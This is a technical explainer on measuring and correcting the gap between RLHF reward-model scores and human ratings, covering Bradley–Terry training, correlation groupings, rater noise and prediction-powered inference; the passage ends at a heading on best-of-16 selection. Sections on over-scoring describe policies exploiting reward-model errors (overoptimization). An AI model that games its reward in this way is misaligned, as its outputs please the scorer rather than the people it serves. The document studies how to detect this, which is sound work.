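# Closing the gap between reward-model scores and human ratings in RLHF

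## What a reward score and a human rating each measure

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it when they can recognise a good answer, such as a clear explanation or a tactful reply, but cannot write a rule for one. People cannot judge every answer a model produces during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their judgments and score the answers. Its scores often differ from the ratings people give the same answers.

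RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. It is now one of several stages in training a commercial model, alongside instruction tuning and training on tasks whose answers a program can check (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Language models now supply many of the preference labels that once only people could give, but according to Lambert, the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

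### The training loop

RLHF has three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers so that it responds to requests instead of continuing the text. Next, they collect people's comparisons of responses and train the reward model on them. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, responds to new prompts, the reward model scores each response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, during this last step.

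*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied an early full version of the loop to summaries of Reddit posts. Labelers read a post and two summaries, then picked the better summary. The released dataset holds 64,832 of these choices. The reward model started as a copy of the fine-tuned summarizer, with a new output layer that produces a single number. The team could then sample summaries from the improved policy, have labelers compare them, and repeat the process. A reward model trained on such data has no single standard to learn, because people often disagree about which summary is better. Even with close supervision, labelers agreed with the researchers on only 77% of a test set of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%.

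### From comparisons to a score

A comparison says which of two responses won. To get from there to a number for each response, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that people prefer one response depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_1) - r_\theta(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

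Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, and $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the score that the reward model with adjustable parameters $\theta$ gives response $y$. The symbol $\succ$ means "wins against", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A response has a 50% chance of winning if the scores are equal, 73% if it leads by 1, and 95% if it leads by 3.

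Training then adjusts $\theta$ to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For one comparison, with $y_c$ the response the person chose and $y_r$ the one they rejected, the loss to minimize is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

and the training run minimizes its average over all comparisons. If the chosen response leads by 2, the loss is about 0.13. If it trails by 2, the loss is about 2.13, so confident mistakes dominate the corrections. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

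Adding 10 to every score would leave the reward model's loss unchanged, so a score of 2.1 does not indicate quality on its own. Stiennon and colleagues used a convenient convention, shifting their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the score as a summary of whatever the raters were responding to in the samples they saw, and using the Bradley–Terry model does not require believing that human values are a single number. If the raters were responding to a confident tone, the score will reflect that tone, a risk that another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), points out. Pooling many raters does not remove such influences. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the pooled score depends on how developers sampled the pairs and which label model and loss they picked, so it is not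 a neutral "human preference."

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a large score gap between two answers means that raters consistently prefer one, not necessarily that they think it is much better. Suppose two answers differ by one typing error and 95% of raters pick the clean one. The corresponding score gap is about 3, but on a 1-to-5 scale the same raters might give the two answers 4.3 and 4.2.

### The KL-regularized objective

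If the policy simply maximized the score, it could drift into kinds of text that the reward model never saw in training, where its scores are guesses. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\ y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

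The first term is the average score over prompts $x$ from a training set $\mathcal{D}$ and responses $y$ that the policy $\pi$ writes to them. In the second, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL distance, which measures how far the policy's distribution of outputs has moved from the starting model's, also averaged over the prompts. The number $\beta$ scales the penalty for moving, which for a single response is $\beta\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$. With $\beta = 0.1$ (an illustrative value), a response that has become 20 times as likely as under the starting model loses about 0.3 from its score. Stiennon and colleagues include the term because it discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and keeps outputs close to those on which the reward model was trained.

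The objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives:

$$\pi_\star(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r_\theta(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The score sits inside an exponential, and so do its errors. Take two responses that the starting model writes equally often and that people like equally well, and let the reward model score one of them 0.5 too high. With $\beta = 0.1$ the ideal policy writes that one $e^5$, or about 148, times as often as the other. (These numbers too are only an illustration, and a real training run need not reach the optimum, but it pulls in the same direction.)

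The policy's training objective does not include human ratings. People compare responses before this stage to provide data for the reward model, and judge the policy afterward to check whether it has improved. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, describe the reward model, the policy and the final evaluation as numerically decoupled. In their view, nobody has proven the assumption that a higher average reward score will go with a better evaluation.

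### Forms of human evaluation

There are several ways to measure what people think of a response. In a pairwise choice, a rater sees two responses to one prompt and picks one. A graded preference also records how strongly the rater prefers one to the other. Lambert gives a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point version that doesn't allow ties.

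A human rater places a single response on a scale whose points have stated meanings. In Lambert's example of a 1-to-5 scale, 5 means correct, clear and notably helpful, 3 means acceptable but nothing special, and 1 means incorrect or unhelpful. Stiennon and colleagues used a 1-to-7 scale and had labelers rate coverage, accuracy and coherence separately, as well as overall quality. A rating is meant to be comparable across prompts, but a reward score is not guaranteed to be.

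The remaining forms describe whole models. A win rate is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer one model's responses to another's, or to a fixed set of references. An Elo score combines many win rates into one number per model, on a scale where a model that leads by $\Delta$ points is expected to win a fraction $1/(1+10^{-\Delta/400})$ of its comparisons. This is the Bradley–Terry formula in other units, so one unit of reward score corresponds to about 174 Elo points. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) uses this conversion to compare the two scores. The conversion is only as accurate as the reward model's predictions of the human choices from which Elo scores are calculated.

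Reward models usually train on pairwise choices, even when raters gave more detailed judgments. Crowdworkers for Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, marked how strongly they preferred a response, but the team dropped the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equal yes-or-no labels. Developers who start from ratings often turn them into pairs, for instance by matching the top-rated response with a random lower-rated one. They usually report final results as win rates, Elo scores and average ratings. Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward model on choices and then reported that people preferred the summaries of their small RLHF model to the references 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size without RLHF. They also collected ratings on a 7-point scale, which the reward model had not been trained on, and their larger RLHF model received a perfect 7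 for overall quality on 45% of its summaries, compared with 23% for the references.

### How the two scores can part

Reward scores can differ from human ratings in two ways. A ranking error occurs when the reward model orders two responses to the same prompt differently from the human raters. A level error can arise only after the scores are converted to the human scale. It occurs when the converted scores are too high or too low on average, even if their order is right. In a hypothetical example, raters give two answers 4.2 and 3.1. Converted scores of 4.8 and 3.7 have a level error of 0.6 but no ranking error. Converted scores of 3.4 and 3.9 have a ranking error but no level error, because their average matches the raters' average.

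If the reward model scores every response to a prompt too high by the same amount, the excess cancels in the normalizing constant $Z(x)$ and the optimal policy doesn't change. The error can still mislead someone reading the scores, who might take a converted average of 4.5 as evidence that users will be delighted. An error that inflates the scores of only some responses to a prompt changes what the policy learns.

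We therefore need to look at single responses. An over-scored response has a high reward score and a low human rating, and an under-scored response has the reverse. The table sorts four invented answers to "Should I keep bread in the fridge?"

| | High human rating | Low human rating |
|---|---|---|
| **High reward score** | *Agreement.* A short paragraph: no, because starch hardens fastest just above freezing; freeze what you won't eat soon. | *Over-scored.* Five tidy paragraphs under headings, assured in tone, on how the cold of a fridge stops bread from going stale. |
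| **Low reward score** | *Under-scored.* "No, it goes stale faster there. Counter or freezer." | *Agreement.* "Bread is a food made from flour and water." |

"High" and "low" need cut-offs, and changing the cut-offs moves borderline cases between cells. When one answer to a prompt is over-scored and another is under-scored, the reward model always ranks the two in the wrong order. It can also swap two good answers when neither score is far off.

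Researchers have found reward models both over-scoring and under-scoring text relative to human judgment. Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on a question about how US presidential elections work. One answer apologized for not knowing. The other was fluent but said there were 270 electors (there are 538), and the reward models strongly favored it. The team notes that people had written both answers, while the reward models had trained only on text from language models, which may be why the mistake was so bad. The best example of under-scoring involves brevity. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers make small edits that improved a summary. When the edit also made the summary shorter, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. Across all edits, the rates were close, at 84.1% for people and 82.8% for the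 reward model.

### Why the direction of the error matters

A measure such as ranking accuracy counts a mistake the same whichever way it goes. Training does not. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work out which outputs gain probability under policy gradient, the family of algorithms that RLHF mostly uses. In their simplest case the push on a response $y$ is

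$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is its current probability, $r(y)$ its score and $\bar r$ the policy's current average score. An over-scored response lies above the average, so it becomes more likely, and as it becomes more likely the push on it can grow. Carried far enough, this is one route to overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising after the human ratings have stopped. An under-scored response lies below the average and gets pushed down.

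Shang and colleagues conclude that errors of the second sort are usually harmless, and sometimes helpful, unless the response in question is the best one available. In one of their simulations, the best output has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. A policy trained on the true rewards first shifts its probability to the mediocre output and stalls there. When the mediocre output is wrongly scored −1, the policy goes straight to the best one. The proofs assume a much simplified policy, a single prompt and exact gradients, so they establish a tendency but not its size in a real chatbot. The exception also matters more than it may seem to, because if users would have liked the curt bread answer most, the policy moves away from it and the loss never shows up in the scores.

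Evidence from neighboring settings points the same way. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) covers best-of-N selection, in which a system draws N responses and returns one that the reward model approves, and contains a theorem that false approvals put a hard ceiling on quality while false rejections only slow the approach to it. The ceiling is easy to work out. Let a fraction $p$ of responses be good, let the reward model approve a fraction $f$ of the bad ones, and let it reject a fraction $m$ of the good ones. With many draws, the chance of returning a good response approaches

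$$\frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m)+(1-p)f}$$

Suppose $p = 0.5$. With a false-approval rate of $f = 0.2$ and no false rejections, the ceiling is 83%. With a false-rejection rate of $m = 0.5$ and no false approvals, it is 100%. With both errors present, it falls to 71%, so false rejections do lower the ceiling when there are also false approvals. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025), an experimental study of models that reward their own answers without human raters, found that over-rewarding did much more damage than under-rewarding at the same total amount of error. Removing every under-reward helped less than removing some of the over-rewards.

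Training also makes under-scored responses harder to find, because the policy becomes less likely to write them. Early in training, the policy still writes some curt, correct answers, and a rater who sees one can flag its low score. Later checkpoints seldom write such answers unless they closely resemble something that scores well. A developer who sends raters only the final checkpoint's responses will therefore find many over-scored responses and hardly any under-scored ones, even if the reward model made both mistakes equally often on the starting model's text.

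## How to measure the disagreement on the same outputs

To compare reward scores with human ratings, a developer needs both for the same responses. An average score from this week's checkpoint and an average rating from last month's describe different text, so the difference between them mixes changes in the policy with errors in the reward model. A clean measurement takes six steps:

1. Draw prompts at random from the kind the policy will face, leaving out any on which the reward model trained.
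2. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current checkpoint, with the same sampling settings as in training.
3. Strip out anything that shows which model wrote a response, and shuffle the order.
4. Have several people rate each response independently, without seeing its reward score.
5. Score exactly the same texts with the reward model.
6. Compare the two sets of numbers, prompt by prompt as well as overall.

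Each prompt needs at least two responses, because a ranking error can't be detected from one. It also helps to rate some responses from earlier checkpoints as a separate batch, since the current checkpoint may no longer produce the kinds of answers that the reward model under-scores.

Human ratings are the expensive part of this measurement. Stiennon and colleagues usually paid for only one label per comparison, but drew 10–20% of each labeler's questions from a shared pool to check how often labelers agreed. Labelers also wrote down what they took each summary to mean before reading the original post, which revealed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might have missed.

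Developers also have to decide which raters to trust. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, dropped 151 of its 972 main judgments over incomplete answers, failed attention checks and other odd behavior. Setting the exclusion rules before anyone sees the reward scores is safer, because a developer who has seen them may dismiss ratings as careless when they disagree with the reward model.

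### What each statistic detects

Suppose the measurement covers two prompts with three responses each, and we convert reward-model scores to the human scale by halving them and adding 1.5. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score | 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human rating | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Converted score | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4 | 3.5 |
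| Converted score minus rating | −0.5 | −2 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1 | +1.5 |

Within-prompt pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs of responses to the same prompt that the reward model puts in the same order as the raters. The reward model gets one of prompt A's three pairs wrong, scoring A1 above A2 when the raters prefer A2. It orders all three pairs for prompt B correctly, so its accuracy is 5 out of 6. This statistic counts ranking errors but not level errors. It also gives the same weight to a swap of two nearly equal answers as to a swap of the best and the worst.

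If the raters tied two responses, there is no right order, so the simplest course is to leave the pair out. If the reward model tied them, the pair should count as half right, because a coin toss would get half of such pairs right. Reward models seldom tie because their scores are finer-grained, but how ties are counted can matter a great deal when the scores come from a language model prompted to act as a judge. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score chatbot answers from 0 to 100. The judge used only about 20 different values, and about two thirds of the pairs tied. Its accuracy was 67.6% without the ties and 55.2% with each tie counted as half right.

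Pearson correlation measures how closely scores and ratings follow a rising straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(h_i-\bar h)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the reward score of response $i$, $h_i$ is its human rating, and the bars mark averages. Pearson correlation is 1 for a perfect rising line, 0 for no linear relation and −1 for a perfect falling line. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so it is 1 for any relation that always rises, even a curved one. If a reward model scores brilliant answers only slightly above good ones, this lowers its Pearson correlation but not its Spearman correlation. Adding a constant to every score changes neither correlation, so neither detects a level error.

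For level errors we need the converted scores $m_i$:

$$\text{mean signed error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (m_i-h_i), \qquad \text{mean absolute error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |m_i-h_i|$$

In the table, the conversion puts prompt A's answers 1 point too low on average and prompt B's 1 point too high. These errors cancel, so the signed errors add up to 0 and, taken alone, would make the conversion look perfect. The mean absolute error of 1.0 shows that there are errors, but it doesn't separate ranking errors from level errors or show their direction.

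A judge's scores can have a high rank correlation with human ratings and still be too high or too low on average. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), a language-model judge and 16 human experts rated the same answers on a 1-to-5 scale. The Spearman correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' average exceeded 0.89 on two of the criteria. Yet the judge's mean score was 3.53 and the experts' was 4.58, a mean signed error of about −1.05. Anyone who used the judge to decide which answers to release would have rejected many that the experts liked.

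Researchers use a separate measure, expected calibration error, to check whether human raters really prefer an output 73% of the time when it scores 1 point higher than another.

### Within prompts and across prompts

The two correlations for the illustration depend on how we group the responses. If we pool all six, the Pearson correlation is only 0.28. If we first subtract each prompt's mean from its scores and from its ratings, it is 0.75. The arithmetic shows where the difference comes from:

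$$r_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{3}{\sqrt{28 \times 4}} \approx 0.28, \qquad r_{\text{within}} = \frac{3}{\sqrt{4 \times 4}} = 0.75$$

Only the spread of the reward scores has changed, from 28 to 4. The reward model scores prompt B's answers 4 points higher on average, while the raters find the two sets equally good. Bradley–Terry training never compares answers to different prompts, so it does nothing to prevent such an offset. Of the nine pairs with one answer from each prompt, the raters tied three, and the reward model ranks three of the other six correctly, which is no better than chance.

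Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, split the squared error in a similar way. For the $n$ responses to one prompt, with errors $e_j = m_j - h_j$ and average error $\bar e$,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j-\bar e)^2 + \bar e^{\,2}$$

The first term on the right measures errors in the relative scores of a prompt's responses, and the second measures the error in the prompt's overall level. In the illustration, the mean squared error is 1.33, of which 0.33 comes from relative errors and 1.00 from the level error.

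Here pooling makes the reward model look worse at ordering answers than it is, but it can also make a useless model look good. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) gives an extreme case from an annual contest for metrics that score machine translations. The organizers deliberately included a metric that used only the source text, so it gave every translation of a text the same score. Its correlation with human scores within texts was 0.000, but its pooled Pearson correlation was 0.262 for English to German. That placed it 13th of 26 metrics, ahead of the long-established BLEU at 0.149. Presumably some texts are harder to translate well than others, and the metric's scores reflected that.

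Landesberg found a milder version with the GPT-5 judge. On 5,000 prompts with four answers each, the pooled correlation was 0.47 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.27. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Choosing the answer the judge scored highest for each prompt gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given. The reference scores came with an existing dataset and were not new human ratings, so the result is better evidence of how much the two correlations can differ than of how well GPT-5 predicts human ratings.

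For testing automatic metrics, *Ties Matter* (2023) defines one correlation with no grouping, one grouped by item and one grouped by system. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024) combined four groupings with three coefficients to get 12 measures. Any two of these measures ranked the metrics differently, and the rankings differed more when the grouping changed than when the coefficient did. A correlation with human ratings is therefore hard to interpret if the report doesn't state the grouping.

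Grouping by item usually means computing one correlation per prompt and averaging them, which works poorly with only three or four responses per prompt. If raters score four responses 5, 5, 5 and 4.9, that prompt's correlation depends on how the reward model scores the last one, yet it counts as much in the average as the correlation for a prompt whose ratings run from 1 to 5. Dilanni and Deutsch avoid this by taking the score differences between all pairs of responses to the same prompt and computing a single correlation over those differences. If every prompt has the same number of responses, the result equals the mean-subtracted correlation, so both methods give 0.75 in the illustration.

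They also ran a sanity check, which assumed that a second round of human annotation should predict the first better than any automatic metric does. On English–German translations from 2023, their measure ranked two repeat rounds of human annotation first and second. A form of pairwise accuracy that gives credit for ties ranked them fifth and eighth, behind several automatic metrics, probably because it gives trivial preferences full weight. But a single extreme score can distort the difference-based correlation, so it helps to look for outliers first.

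Within-prompt numbers matter most for training the policy, because adding the same offset to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Cross-prompt numbers matter when a developer filters a dataset by score. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested six open reward models as filters on 378 prompts with four answers each, which people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The top-scoring 30% of answers had an average rating between 3.20 and 3.33, depending on the reward model. Random selection would have given 2.83 and perfect selection 3.73. Most of the shortfall from perfect selection, between 0.36 and 0.48 points, came from taking too many answers from the wrong prompts. Ordering mistakes within prompts accounted for about 0.04 to 0.06.

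Prompt offsets can contain information that is useful for selecting answers. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted an estimated baseline for each prompt, the order of answers within each prompt stayed the same, but the average rating of the selected answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points. They also trained pairs of reward models that differed only in whether the training loss included each prompt's mean rating. At the larger of two model sizes, the version without it had slightly better within-prompt accuracy (76.1% against 75.3%), but the answers it selected were rated 0.12 points lower. A developer who plans to use a reward model for both training and filtering has to measure both within-prompt accuracy and the ratings of the selected answers.

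### The ceiling set by rater noise

Each of the answers in that filtering test had only one human rating, so part of the distance to perfect selection was noise that no reward model could have predicted. We can estimate how much noise there is. Write a rating as $h = t + \varepsilon$, where $t$ is the average that an unlimited pool of raters would give the response and $\varepsilon$ is the deviation of the people who happened to rate it. The reliability of the ratings is the share of their variance that comes from $t$:

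$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(t)}{\mathrm{Var}(h)}$$

To estimate it, collect two independent sets of ratings for the same responses and correlate them. A perfect reward model would output $t$ exactly, and its correlation with the observed ratings would be

$$\mathrm{Corr}(t,h) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(t)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(t)\,\mathrm{Var}(h)}} = \sqrt{\rho}$$

If the human ratings have a reliability of 0.6, even a perfect reward model would correlate with them at only about 0.77. A reward model with an observed correlation of 0.62 has reached about 80% of that ceiling, so we would expect it to correlate at about 0.80 with noise-free ratings.

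More raters raise the ceiling. If one rating has reliability $\rho$, the average of $k$ independent ratings has reliability

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Averaging three ratings with a reliability of 0.6 each gives a reliability of 0.82 and raises the ceiling to 0.90. The formula also helps explain why, in the managerial decision study, the judge correlated more strongly with the experts' average than individual experts did with one another. An average over 16 people contains far less noise than any one person's ratings and is therefore easier to correlate with, so the finding doesn't show that the judge was better than an expert.

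Reliability depends on how much the responses differ, so it has to be measured on the same responses, grouped the same way, as the correlation it is meant to limit. Ratings can be reliable across all prompts but much less so among four similar answers to one prompt. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. Scores from six leading reward models correlated less well with the average ratings among answers of similar quality, and also among the answers on which raters disagreed most.

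Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that reward models handle subtle and contested differences badly. That may be right, but some of the drop would appear with any imperfect model. If the answers in a subset are all about equally good, errors of the same size make up more of the variance. When ratings of an answer spread over the whole scale, their average tends to fall near the middle, so average ratings in a contested subset also cover a narrow range. A noise ceiling for each subset would account for the raters' share of the drop, and comparing the size of the reward model's errors across subsets would help explain the rest.

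Noise in the ratings averages out of the mean signed error, so one rating per response is sufficient to estimate it if there are enough responses. But noise inflates the mean absolute error. If ratings are normally distributed around $t$ with a standard deviation of 0.8, even a perfect model would have a mean absolute error of about 0.64. High reliability does not rule out mistakes that all the raters share.

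### Agreement rates in 2020 and since

The simplest measure of rater noise in pairwise choices is how often two people choose the same response. Stiennon and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. They also compared their larger reward model with labelers on summaries from three different models. The ranges are one standard error.

| Source of both summaries | Two labelers agree | Reward model and labeler agree |
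|---|---|---|
| Smaller fine-tuned model | 68.6% ± 1.7 | 70.8% ± 1.8 |
| Larger fine-tuned model | 70.8% ± 2.6 | 69.7% ± 1.1 |
| Larger model after RLHF | 60.4% ± 5.9 | 62.3% ± 2.1 |

The reward model predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler did. On the smaller model's summaries, it also agreed with the researchers 78.0% of the time, about as often as the labelers did.

In the last row, the reward model's agreement with labelers is about 7 points lower on the RLHF policy's summaries than on those of the larger fine-tuned model. Agreement between labelers is also lower, by about 10 points, though with a wide margin of error. The pairs were harder for people too, so the reward model's drop is not clear evidence that it breaks down on unfamiliar text. An accuracy figure for a reward model therefore needs a human agreement rate for the same pairs, especially when a developer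 is comparing checkpoints.

Agreement in the project ranged from about 65% for the least skilled labelers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most skilled on the easiest. Taking the majority choice of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Researchers agreed with each other about 95% of the time after discussing the comparisons, which suggests that some of the disagreement came from oversights or loose criteria rather than taste.

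Those figures are six years old, but recent ones are in the same range. *TaP* (2025), a paper on generating preference data, reports human agreement of nearly 80% on 300 pairs and compares it with 60–75% in other work. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. They agreed more on law and science than on the arts and daily life.

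People are not fully consistent with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 cases. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. With so few cases, the overall rate could easily be 10 points off, but the difference supports recording how strong a preference is as well as which response it favors.

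Raw agreement includes agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, rescales it so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. For the research reports, 71.4% agreement with a chance level of about 50% gives a kappa of 0.43. The paper reports 0.428 for Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters. The correction matters most when one answer is very common. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators agreed on 97.75% of one set of judgments, but the rate expected by chance was 97.77%, so kappa was −0.010. Each annotator had given nearly every item the same verdict, so their agreement didn't show that they could spot the exceptions. A developer looking for rare over-scored responses will probably have the same problem.

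A reward model can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other. Suppose a fraction $p$ of raters, at least half, prefer one of two responses. Two random raters then agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. A model that always picks the more popular response agrees with a random rater with probability $p$, which is at least as high. The rubric paper therefore sets the bound too low when it calls the human agreement rate of 71.4% a practical upper bound for its own model, which reached 65.68%.

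If all 5,651 pairs were equally contested, a 71.4% agreement rate would mean $p \approx 0.83$, and a perfect model would match a single rater 83% of the time. If raters were unanimous on some pairs and chose at random on the rest, a perfect model would score 71.4%. The real ceiling is between these two figures for single-rater labels, and at least as high for majority-vote labels. *TaP* gives an example in which people agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time, yet agreement between a person and a language-model annotator reached 90.33%.

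### Correcting many scores with a few ratings

Sometimes a developer just wants to know how people would rate the current checkpoint on average. Rating 10,000 outputs costs too much, and the average converted score may be wrong. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it for any situation with a few expensive measurements and many cheap predictions. For an average rating the estimate is

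$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m(\tilde y_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(h_j - m(y_j)\big)$$

where $m$ is the converted score, the $\tilde y_i$ are the $N$ outputs without human ratings, and the $y_j$ are the $n$ outputs with ratings $h_j$. The first term is the average score on the large set. The second is the average of human rating minus converted score on the small set, which is the mean signed error with its sign reversed.

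As an illustration, let the average converted score on 10,000 outputs be 4.1. On 200 rated outputs, let the human rating minus the converted score average −0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The estimate is 4.1 − 0.5 = 3.6. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the small set, so the 95% margin is

$$1.96 \times \frac{0.8}{\sqrt{200}} \approx 0.11$$

and the developer can report 3.6 ± 0.11. If human ratings have a standard deviation of 1.0, the same 200 ratings without the reward model would give a margin of 0.14, and it would take about 310 ratings to get down to 0.11.

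The estimate stays correct on average even if the reward model is bad. If the model scored every output half a point higher, the first term would rise by 0.5, the second would fall by 0.5, and the total would stay the same. But a bad reward model widens the margin of error, because the differences between ratings and scores vary more.

This only works if the rated outputs are a random sample of the same outputs whose average the developer wants. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) states the conditions for a related use, with language models standing in for survey respondents. Both samples must be independent draws from the same population, and the predictions must not depend on the data used for the estimate. There are several easy ways to violate these conditions:

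- Raters see only the 200 highest-scoring outputs. High scores contain more than their share of over-scoring, so the average difference might be −1.1, and the estimate would drop to 3.0.
- The developer reuses ratings of an earlier checkpoint. If the average difference was −0.2 at that point, the estimate would be 3.9, and it would miss everything that has gone wrong since.
- The developer fits the conversion to the same 200 ratings. The differences then look smaller than they would on fresh outputs, and the margin is too narrow.

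The formula for the margin also assumes independent outputs. If the 200 outputs in the illustration come from 50 prompts with four responses each, errors within a prompt are likely to be correlated, and the true margin is wider. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski and Landesberg account for this in their intervals by resampling whole prompts instead of single responses.

The basic method has a weakness: if the scores predict ratings badly, the margin can be wider than with the human ratings alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight $\lambda$ on the scores:

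$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m(\tilde y_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(h_j - \lambda\, m(y_j)\big)$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ removes the scores from the formula, and setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the basic method. The best value depends on how strongly scores and ratings vary together, which the developer can estimate from the rated sample. With $\lambda$ tuned, the scores no longer need to be on the human scale, so the developer can use the raw reward in the formula.

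In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) work out how many human ratings this saves when comparing two systems on the same inputs. If unrated outputs far outnumber rated ones, the share saved is about the square of the correlation between the two systems' human score differences and their automatic score differences. A correlation of 0.5 saves a quarter of the ratings, and one of 0.27 saves only 7%.

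When two checkpoints answer the same prompts, an offset shared by both responses cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The offset remains in the average rating of a single checkpoint, so the pooled correlation is the relevant one there.

A corrected average does not show which outputs are over-scored. In the illustration, every output might be half a point too high, with noisy raters causing all the scatter, or the raters might be exact, with 28% of outputs about 1.8 points too high and the rest scored correctly. Both cases give an average difference of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8. Rating the same 200 outputs a second time would distinguish them, because large differences would recur on the same outputs only in the second case.

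## Why the gap widens as the policy is trained

Suppose a checkpoint's converted scores average 4.6 on the training prompts, while people who try it out give it an average rating of 3.5. Before training, the two averages were close together. (The figures in this example are invented.) The gap of 1.1 points can have four sources:

- The reward model may already have scored the starting model's responses too high.
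- Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, and many of these score highly because of an error in their favor.
- The policy begins to write kinds of text that were missing from the reward model's training data, where its errors may be larger.
- The average score and the average rating may come from different prompts.

To put a number on each source, let $b$ be the average error (converted score minus human rating) on the starting model's responses. A share $w$ of the checkpoint's responses are of new kinds, with average error $e_{\text{new}}$, and the rest are of familiar kinds, with average error $e_{\text{old}}$. All these errors refer to the raters' prompts. Let $s$ be the checkpoint's average score on the training prompts minus its average score on the raters' prompts. Then

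$$\text{gap} = b + (1-w)(e_{\text{old}}-b) + w(e_{\text{new}}-b) + s$$

With $b=0.1$, $w=0.25$, $e_{\text{old}}=0.4$, $e_{\text{new}}=2.0$ and $s=0.3$, the four terms are about 0.10, 0.23, 0.48 and 0.30, which add up to the gap of 1.1.

The developer can find $b$ by having people rate the starting model's responses, and $s$ by running the reward model on the texts that people rated. The two middle terms are harder to separate because there is no sharp border between familiar and new text. One workable rule is to call a response new if the starting model was very unlikely to write it.

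Even if the errors on the starting model's responses cancel in the average, training breaks the balance by favoring the responses with positive errors.

### The selection effect in best-of-16

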